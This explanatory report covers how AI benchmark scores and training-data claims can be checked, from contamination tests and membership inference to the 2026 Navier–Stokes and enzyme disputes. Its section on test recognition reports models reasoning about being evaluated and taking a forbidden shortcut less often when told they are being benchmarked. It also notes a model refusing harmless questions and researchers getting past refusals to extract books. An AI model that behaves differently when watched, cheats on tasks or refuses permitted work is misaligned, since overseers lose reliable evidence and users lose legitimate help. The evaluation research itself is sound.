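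The review showed that OpenAI could have trained on the questions, but not that it did. Because nobody outside OpenAI can now rule this out, a later model's high score on one of those tests is weaker evidence than it would otherwise have been. A later section explains how outsiders try to detect such contamination.

OpenAI stopped training on API data by default in March 2023. Test questions pasted into a chat window may still be used for training if the user hasn't opted out. Anyone testing a closed model has to send the company the questions and rely on its terms of service to keep them out of training. With an open-weight model, the questions never have to leave the researcher's computer.

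### One right answer or sixteen

A single score can also hide how unevenly a model performs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

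From those six attempts they estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly four times in a row. This consistency score is the share of all possible sets of four answers, drawn from the six, that are entirely right. A model with five right answers out of six has an ordinary score of 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets are entirely right, so its consistency score is 33%. For a family, they multiplied the consistency scores of its four questions to get the chance of 16 correct answers in 16 attempts.

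| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Any model that makes occasional errors will do worse when it has to succeed 16 times, so some of this drop is to be expected. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors had been spread randomly across questions, it would have passed only about 49% of the families. It passed 80.5% because its errors were concentrated on certain questions.

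Researchers who repeat a question to see whether the answer is stable would have missed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, because the model usually gave the same wrong answer each time. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and 97.5% of the time on four tries in a row. Rewording the questions might have been more useful, since most of the failing question families, each with four versions of a question, had a problem with only one version.

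Settings made a large difference too. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A researcher who chooses the cheaper, low setting may therefore get results well below the headline score.

These results overstate the trouble most researchers would have. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. The human volunteers answered each original question only once, with 90.8% accuracy, so nobody knows how people would do on 16 tries.

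Still, the ranking differs from others. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general index but came ninth on this exam, partly because it refused a few harmless questions. Neither ranking is wrong, but they can't replace a test on the researcher's own task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

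### Models that recognise a test

Every test assumes that a model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption has become harder to defend. In a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a remark that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the institute's findings as evidence that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

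The 96% figure does not measure how often awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's own audit came closer. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that this awareness had affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

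Two experiments suggest that what a model infers about a test's purpose matters more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct description of what the evaluation measured improved its results, while a wrong one worsened them. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, although one would expect the opposite if they behaved well only when tested.

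The other experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

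These experiments examined safety and cheating, not factual accuracy. Recognising a test can't give a model facts it never learned, but it could make the model guess more or less often, which would change its error rate. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the model with the same prompts and documents they will use in their study.

### What private and fresh questions solve

If a test's questions are secret, a developer cannot train on them or tune a model to them. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private questions more weight in its general index in September. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science test on which the best models no longer differed much. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

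How far a private test can be trusted depends on who can see it. FrontierMath was kept from the public, but OpenAI had access to most of it. Google owns *Humanity's First Exam* and also makes some of the models ranked on it, though it is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's models took the top two places.

Newly written questions offer similar protection without having to stay secret for long. For reasoning or coding, testers can write new problems after the model's release. Factual recall is harder to test this way because a model without a search engine cannot know about events after its training, so the new questions must be about facts from before then.

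Neither kind of test prevents a company from trying 20 versions and reporting one, or from testing a version it does not sell. Solving those problems requires independent testers who use the product customers get and publish every result. Evaluators working inside a company could also find out how many versions it had tried.

Researchers can make a small private test from material that has never been online. If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. That is too wide to tell two leading models apart, but narrow enough to show that a model advertised as 95% accurate is less accurate in the researcher's field.

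## Detecting from outside what a model was trained on

Researchers can keep their own test questions offline, but accounts of past events are already public. An economist testing whether a language model can forecast recessions might show it news from early 2007 and ask what will happen to growth. If the training data included accounts of the 2008 crash, a correct answer may come from those accounts rather than from any ability to forecast.

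### Forecasts of the past

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, checked how many economic figures GPT-4o had memorised by asking it for the value of a named indicator on a given date. For dates before October 2023, the stated end of the model's training data, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the American unemployment rate and 0.15 points for GDP growth. For later dates, the average errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points.

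Some researchers try to get around this by telling the model to ignore later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before this artificial cutoff, 98.0% of quarters between it and the model's real training cutoff, and 40% of quarters after the real one. An accuracy of 98% is much too high to come from forecasting, though the 40% is a poor measure of the model's forecasting skill because it covers only about five quarters.

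Removing names and dates from a text doesn't reliably stop a model from recognising it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening statement from a company's earnings call with the company, places, numbers and dates blanked out. The model still identified the company (Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year. It also recognised every such statement from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

They also argue that, in principle, no instruction can solve the problem. A right answer about 2011 may come from good reasoning or from memory, and a wrong one may come from bad reasoning or from remembering the outcome and imitating a forecaster who did not know it. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the answers alone. They face the same problem with a model that a company has fine-tuned to "forget" recent events, because it may only have learned to withhold the information.

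Good results on past events therefore don't prove skill, though they may not always come from memory. Forecasts made before the outcome is known are better evidence. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of American inflation and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When they asked it to simulate forecasts for past periods, the results were comparable to existing benchmarks. Memory would produce this difference, but inflation may also have been harder to predict in the real-time period.

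The problem can affect labelling as well as forecasting. A model that knows about the 2008 crash may label an article about house prices from 2007 as negative, even though a reader at the time would have found it optimistic. If the researcher then tests whether negative articles predicted falling prices, the model's knowledge of the crash could create the relationship. Human coders today have the same hindsight, so comparing the model's labels with theirs would not reveal the problem. Tasks such as extracting a company's name or counting words are much safer, because knowing what happened later doesn't change the answer.

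Ludwig and colleagues' no-leakage condition, described earlier, concerns whether the texts in a researcher's sample were in the model's training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues address a broader problem, since the training data can reveal how a company fared even if it doesn't include the earnings call being studied. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) starts from the premise that the usual remedies fail, and offers a method meant to diagnose the problem in a given study instead of removing it.

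### Why a cutoff date is not enough

Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend testing a model only on events after its training data ends, but this depends on the stated cutoff date being right. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company may update a model without changing the official date. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its data from pretraining and later training stages may come from after the stated cutoff.

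Lopez-Lira and colleagues write that there is no evidence that training on human feedback extends a model's knowledge. Their results support this for GPT-4o, whose recall collapsed for information from after October 2023. But researchers can't assume that every closed model behaves the same way, and they can check only the facts they think to ask about.

An article published before the cutoff may also be missing from the training data. A cutoff of April 2023 means that the newest data is from about then, but the company may have collected a particular newspaper's articles a year earlier, in which case the data would not include that newspaper's articles from March 2023.

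Recording predictions in advance avoids most of these difficulties, but researchers then have to wait for the outcomes and may need many of them. If a researcher checks a large study of past events by adding a handful of later ones, there will usually be too few later events to distinguish the model's skill from its memory.

### Scoring how familiar a text is

Other researchers use membership inference to test whether a specific text was in a model's training data. The test scores each text based on how the model responds to it, and classifies the text as part of the training data if the score is above a chosen threshold.

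Most scores use log-probabilities. Training raises the probability a model gives to its training text, so a text the model has seen should, on average, get a higher probability than a similar one it has not seen. But some texts, such as standard legal notices, are easy to predict even if the model has not seen them. Many tests adjust for this, for example by comparing the model's log-probabilities with those of a second model, or with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

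Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a widely used score called Min-K%. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a familiar one contains fewer of them. The score is:

Min-K%(x) = average of log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

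They set k to 20, so the score for a ten-token passage would use only the two least probable tokens. If the model gave those tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, the score would be the average of their natural logarithms, −3.0 and −3.9, or about −3.5. If it gave them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, the score would be about −7.3. With a threshold of −5, the test would classify the first passage as training data and the second as new.

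To test the score, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a collection of 394 Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which the models had probably seen, and 394 about events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have seen. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

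They then applied the score to a version of GPT-3 that was closed but returned the necessary probabilities. They set the threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT seemed to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. For nearly 90% of 100 other copyrighted books, the method classified more than half the excerpts as training data.

### Old texts and new texts

These results looked promising, and other researchers soon proposed many more scores. But texts from 2016 and 2023 differ whether or not a model was trained on them. The newer articles mention newer years, people and events, to which an older model would assign low probability even if it had been trained on neither set.

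Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided this difference by testing the fully open Pythia models. Pythia's developers used a public text collection already divided into training and held-out parts. Both parts came from the same sources and periods, so any difference in scores would reflect the training. Five well-known tests did little better than guessing on nearly every kind of text, with computer code as the main exception.

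The researchers then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards and changed nothing else. For the largest Pythia model, Min-K%'s score rose from 0.517 to 0.719. The improvement came from telling old articles from new ones rather than from detecting which articles the model was trained on.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed the same thing without using a language model at all. They wrote a simple program that counted the words in each text and learned to guess which ones had been in the training data. On the collections built by date, it beat the tests that people had designed for the purpose:

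| Texts | Min-K% | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, split by date | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Books, split by date | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia articles, split at random | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The words that best separated the two groups of Wikipedia articles were years such as 2014 and 2023. For the books, they included contractions such as "didn't", because the formatting had changed. Such differences are hard to remove. Several members of the team had earlier built a collection of old books and matched the two groups by original publication date, but the word counter could still tell them apart by the standard notices that Project Gutenberg, an online library, had added to its files. At least ten new tests had relied on collections of this kind.

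The test isn't good evidence that the books in the GPT-3 study were in the model's training data, because the threshold came from comparing older books with books from 2023. The books may well have been in the training data anyway.

### Why the signal is weak

Developers usually train a model on trillions of tokens and include most texts only about once, so each text leaves little trace. Duan and colleagues found that the tests worked better when a model had gone through the same data several times. Seen and unseen texts also overlap, because people quote each other and repeat stock phrases. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

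The tests can also miss a text that is nearly the same as one in the training data. When Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens in training texts with random ones, the tests tended to classify the altered texts as new. A test set that leaked in a slightly different form might go unnoticed for the same reason.

Better methods help only a little. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one of the strongest known tests, which involves training many similar models for comparison. The test worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its score stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outsiders can't run it on Claude or GPT-6 Astra because they can't train comparable models.

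Pooling many texts is more promising. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents. Suppose a test scores 0.55 on single documents, and its results for different documents are independent and follow a bell curve. Averaging over 100 documents would raise the score to about 0.90, and over 400 to about 0.99. A newspaper with a large archive could therefore learn much more than the author of a single article. But pooling magnifies every consistent difference between the two groups of documents, so a slight change in style between old and new articles would also become a strong, misleading signal.

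### What a proof would require

Someone who accuses a company of training on a text needs to know how often the test would accuse it wrongly. This is the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = P(score above the threshold | the model was trained without the text)

The false positive rate matters because most candidate texts may not have been in the training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate texts were in the training data, and a test flags 70% of those and 30% of the rest. It would flag 70 texts correctly and 270 wrongly.

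Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody outside the company can calculate how often an ordinary text would score high if the model had not been trained on it. Outsiders would have to train the same model many times without the text and count how often the text still scored high. They don't have the training data or the method, and could not afford the computing power if they did. Testing other texts is not a substitute, because the text in question may be unusual in some way that has nothing to do with training.

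Comparing a published book with earlier drafts that only its author has seen is a flawed test of whether a model was trained on the book, because publishing a book changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. If a company removed the Harry Potter books from its training data but kept the reviews, news stories and encyclopedia articles about them, the model would still assign a higher probability to sentences about Harry Potter than to the same sentences about Leo Osborne.

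This is a convincing objection to using membership inference as proof in a dispute. A researcher choosing a benchmark needs less certainty, and could reasonably avoid one that showed signs of having been in a model's training data. But a test that is barely more accurate than guessing isn't much use for that purpose either.

### Comparing a test's order with random shuffles

A valid test of whether a model was trained on a dataset needs some feature of the dataset that could just as easily have been different. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's questions. If the creators shuffled 1,000 questions before publishing them, a model that had never seen the file would be no more likely to favour the published order than any other. A model trained on the file may have partly memorised that order and so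 assign it a higher probability.

The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and gets the model's log-probability for it. The tester then shuffles the questions many times and gets the log-probability of each shuffled version. The p-value is:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) ÷ (number of shuffles + 1)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. A model that had not seen the file would produce this result only 1% of the time. This holds for any model, and the tester doesn't need to know anything else about its training.

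The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles, so very strong evidence requires many of them. Oren and colleagues developed a version that cuts the benchmark into pieces, such as 50 groups of 20 questions. For each piece, it compares the log-probability the model gives the published order with the average for several shuffles, then checks whether the published order's tends to be higher.

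They tried both versions on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained themselves, with ten benchmarks added to its training data. The tests detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times in the data and missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

They also tested four publicly available models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The strongest sign of it was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of school science questions, a result they treat with caution. Across the roughly 30 such tests they ran, the chance of getting at least one value that low by luck was about 3%.

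The order test needs the model's log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, and closed models no longer seem to return these. It also needs a benchmark whose questions were published in random order. If the creators sorted the questions by topic or numbered them, a model might assign the published order a higher probability than other orders without having been trained on the benchmark. Creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions before release and saying that they did.

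A negative result does not rule out that a model saw the benchmark in training. For the models they tested, Oren and colleagues conclude that most of the benchmarks probably did not appear more than two to ten times in the training data. The models could still have seen one copy, a paraphrased version, or the web pages from which the benchmark's creators took the questions. The test also depends on the order of the questions, which a developer would have destroyed by separating and shuffling them.

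### Planting a random marker

The owner of a document can create a similar comparison before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of letters and numbers.
2. Choose one at random, put it in the document, and keep the other 999 secret. On a web page, the string can sit in the code, where readers won't see it.
3. When a new model comes out, get its log-probability for each of the 1,000 strings in that position.
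4. Rank the strings from most to least probable.

If the model was not trained on the document, the published string is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it ranks in the top k of N strings is at most k/N. If it ranks first out of 1,000, p is 0.001, and if it ranks tenth, p is 0.01. This avoids the Leo Osborne problem because a meaningless hidden string should not influence what anyone else writes.

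The model must have learned the string well enough to prefer it, which usually takes many copies. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) put the same random marker in many documents, using either random strings or ordinary letters replaced by near-identical characters. To see how this might work in a large model, they tested the open model BLOOM for hashes, long codes that programmers use to identify files. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in its training data.

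A newspaper could easily put one marker on 90 pages, but the author of a single chapter could not. The method also doesn't work for documents that are already online without a marker. A company that strips hidden code from web pages before training would unintentionally remove the marker, so a low ranking doesn't show that the company left the document out. Ranking the strings requires log-probabilities, as the order test does.

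### Getting a model to reproduce its training text

Sometimes a model will repeat a long passage from its training data. This is called extraction, and it can be strong evidence even though the tester sees only text. Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of the chance that a model would produce a given passage without having been trained on it:

false-positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

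A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage of distinctive prose by coincidence. Even if each token had only two plausible choices, a 50-token passage would have about 10¹⁵ possible versions, and a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one in a trillion chance of getting the right one by luck. This estimate assumes that all the versions are about equally likely, which is never quite true. It also fails if the prompt contains the answer or if the passage is predictable, like a list of consecutive numbers.

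In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that simple, repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT output passages of its training data word for word. Companies have since added safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards.

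They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered these shares of the text:

| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The figures don't show which company trained on more books or which model had memorised the most, because each comes from a single run, the settings differed between models, and GPT-4.1 stopped complying with requests at the end of the first chapter.

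The novel is also an unusually easy case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight Llama model was already known to have memorised, and even then most of their attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. Famous books are widely copied and quoted on the web, so models memorise them much more easily than an obscure monograph.

Extraction shows that the words were in the training data, but not how they got there. The company may have used the book itself or collected web pages where other people had posted it. If the model can only summarise the book, that is much weaker evidence than reproducing a passage, because a model can learn a plot from an encyclopedia article. A failed attempt at extraction doesn't show that the text was absent, because the model may not have memorised it or a safeguard may have blocked the output, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

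### When a model returns only text

Because most of these methods need log-probabilities that closed models withhold, several groups have tried to do without them. One approach, which *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) attributes to Hallinan and colleagues, gives the model the start of a text, collects N continuations and measures how closely they resemble the real one:

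score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ similarity(continuation i, real continuation)

Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, also score texts from sampled output alone. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) applies another text-only test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) uses repeated samples to estimate the probabilities that the company withholds. On open models, the method matched or beat many tests that read the probabilities directly. The paper presents it as a statistically sound alternative to earlier text-only tests, which relied on rules of thumb.

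These methods may replace the missing log-probabilities, but they don't provide a false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues' objection to the older tests also applies to a high score for an ordinary text. Current models are also harder to test because hidden reasoning comes before the answer, and safeguards may stop a model from continuing a text it was trained on.

Planted signals can solve the false-positive problem with text alone. *DyePack* (2025) proposes hiding such signals in benchmarks. For example, the creators of a multiple-choice test might add questions containing ten odd phrases and randomly assign each phrase one of four answers. A model that had never seen the test would have a one-in-four chance of giving the assigned answer for each phrase, and about a 0.0004 chance of doing so for at least eight of the ten. The creators can calculate this probability exactly because they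 assigned the answers at random.

Owners of ordinary text can plant a subtler signal by rewriting it to favour words on a secret, randomly chosen list. A model trained on enough of this text will slightly favour the same words. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) and *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) both report detecting such signals from a model's answers, but for data used in fine-tuning, where each document is part of a much smaller collection. These results are weaker evidence that the signal from one document would be detectable among trillions of tokens of pretraining data. The method in *Leave No TRACE* also works less well when a model's answers are short or leave little choice of words.

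A random code could in principle serve the same purpose. Suppose a historian puts a random nine-digit number in a chapter and later asks a model 1,000 times to complete the sentence containing it. If the number appears in any of the answers, and nobody has copied it elsewhere, the chance of a coincidence is at most one in a million. But getting the model to memorise the number is difficult. The hashes in BLOOM's training data had to occur about 90 times to be detected, even with access to the model's probabilities, so a single copy of the number would probably be undetectable.

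An economist worried about leaked outcomes is better placed, because asking the model for past values by name and date, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues did, requires only text and costs very little. If the answers are accurate, the economist knows not to treat the model's "forecasts" for those dates as forecasts. If they are inaccurate, the model may still have memorized the values and produce them in response to a different prompt, so the safe choice is to have it forecast events that have not happened yet.

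A tester can ask a closed model to continue passages from a famous book and may get convincing proof that the book was in its training data. A text-only test for training on a benchmark can have a known false-positive rate if the benchmark's creators planted random answers in it before releasing it. No outside test is likely to detect that a company trained on a single unpublished document, such as the historian's chapter or the research at issue in the disputes of 2026, and none can show that it did not.

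## Disputes over training data, and what courts and disclosure laws have revealed

In September 2026, two groups of scientists asked whether an AI company had trained on their unpublished work. Each group had shared drafts with a company's models, and that company then announced a result close to theirs. No outside test could answer the question, so nearly everything the public knows about the two cases comes from statements by the people and companies involved. Courts and regulators can demand more than statements, and have done so in some other disputes.

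### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A problem with a million-dollar prize asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed under these equations, which mathematicians call blowing up. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked together privately on this and related questions for nearly a year. They built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had made similar equations blow up by adding an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

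On 15 August they obtained a proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can blow up under a smooth outside force. They posted it at 11:58 p.m. on 7 September, as Scientific American reported. The next day OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, also with a smooth force.

Buckmaster found the use of a force suspicious because almost nobody else seemed to be trying that route. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two of the official prize problem's four versions allow a force, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes giving all the versions to separate groups of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. They also solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and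 Alpöge had not done at that point.

OpenAI admits that Buckmaster and Alpöge influenced it in one way. It began the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and later realised that the rumour was about them. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. The rumour would have given OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on the problem even if it had never seen any of the proof.

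Buckmaster also asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, they replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used."

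In its post of 8 September, OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data (data stripped of names and other personal details) from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Removing personal details protects privacy, but it would leave the mathematics in the pair's work intact.

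The following evening OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a stronger statement, calling it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had affected the system, through training or otherwise. The two months began around 9 July.

| Date | What happened | Does the denial cover Buckmaster's prompts from this time? |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 to early July 2026 | Slow progress on the literature and preliminary results | No |
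| 15 August | First proof of Euler blowup with a smooth force | Yes |
| 22 August | Lean confirms that proof | Yes |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the model it will use | Yes |
| 1 to 5 September | OpenAI's agents work on the prize problems and solve Navier–Stokes | Yes |

The denial therefore covers the breakthrough and everything after it, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article by Tom Howarth in *Science* on 20 October, reports that OpenAI also said an investigation had ruled out any influence from either mathematician's recent Codex activity. Neither statement covers the roughly ten months of sessions before the breakthrough, for which the public has only OpenAI's post of 8 September.

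Questions should arguably focus on the earlier sessions. A company needs time to collect and prepare training data, so a model that began training on 28 August was more likely to learn from conversations held that spring than from ones held that month. The earlier sessions could not have contained the August proof, but they could have included some intermediate results and shown which approach two experts thought promising.

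No public evidence shows that OpenAI's model benefited from the drafts. A very capable model, about 10,000 agents and the published literature are enough to explain the result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the two approaches appeared different. But OpenAI could have removed most of the remaining doubt by extending its denial to the whole project.

### The Copenhagen enzymes

On 23 September Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), chose 3,500 systems for a closer look and wrote reports on 20 of them. The new system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines a reverse transcriptase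 with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but Anthropic does not know what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, first came across these enzymes in 2022. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) summarises what Mestre told the *New York Times*. The Copenhagen team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing, and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

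Mestre later told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and could not show that it had. Mestre thought it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's description implied.

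Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. The first point does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished.

The similarity between the findings is weak evidence of copying. The DNA databases are open to anyone, and a row of repeats in a virus's DNA looks the same to everyone who finds it. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems. An unusual method shared by two mathematical proofs may be stronger evidence, because mathematicians can prove a theorem in many ways.

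Anthropic's own technical report lends some support to Mestre's preferred explanation. The agents ran the search without human intervention, but in the next phase the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to a researcher whom Recul quotes. These facts bear on how much credit Claude deserves, but they don't show whether the drafts were in the training data.

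### What the terms of use allow

Whether a company may train on a scientist's drafts depends largely on the type of account. The usual terms are:

| Where the conversation takes place | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account | May train on it unless the user opts out | May train on it if the user's setting allows this |
| Business or university plan | No training by default | No training by default |
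| API | No training by default | No training by default |

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* describes OpenAI's rules for personal and enterprise accounts. Neither Buckmaster's statement nor OpenAI's post mentions which type of account Buckmaster had or whether training was switched off. If training was off for the whole year, OpenAI's terms would have ruled out training on the sessions, and the company could have said so.

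Anthropic's terms make its reply to Mestre, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, harder to interpret. Since autumn 2025, the terms have allowed Anthropic to train on conversations from personal accounts whose owners permit it, so the reply seems to go further than the terms require. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search, or only some kinds of transcript.

Opting out also has exceptions. According to Research POP's summary of Howarth's article, scientists should look for special rules on feedback and safety reviews. For example, a user who rates an answer may be sending the company the whole conversation under different terms. Also, deleting a conversation may not erase every copy immediately.

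A scientist who never uses a chatbot can still lose control of a draft if someone else uploads it. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), OpenAI studied scientists who had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan and found that more than a quarter used it to assess manuscripts. Many journals forbid or restrict this. Reviewers of grant applications can expose ideas even earlier, and the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, has banned them from uploading applications.

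Some scientists now limit what they share with AI models. *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (张, 2026) describes how Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics in Münster, now uses AI only to find errors in code and first replaces variable names with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, who studies hearing and music in Auckland, forbids students to upload protected information to commercial models. Laurentino's method hides what an experiment is about while still letting the model check the code, but it would not help a mathematician who needs to keep the argument itself secret. An open-weight model running on the mathematician's own computer would keep the argument private, though it would probably be a weaker assistant.

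### Analysis without training

A company that promises not to train on conversations can still study them in other ways, unless the contract forbids that too. Howarth's article in *Science* considers what a company could learn by analysing many conversations together. Even if no model memorised a manuscript, the company might see which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck and which projects seem close to success.

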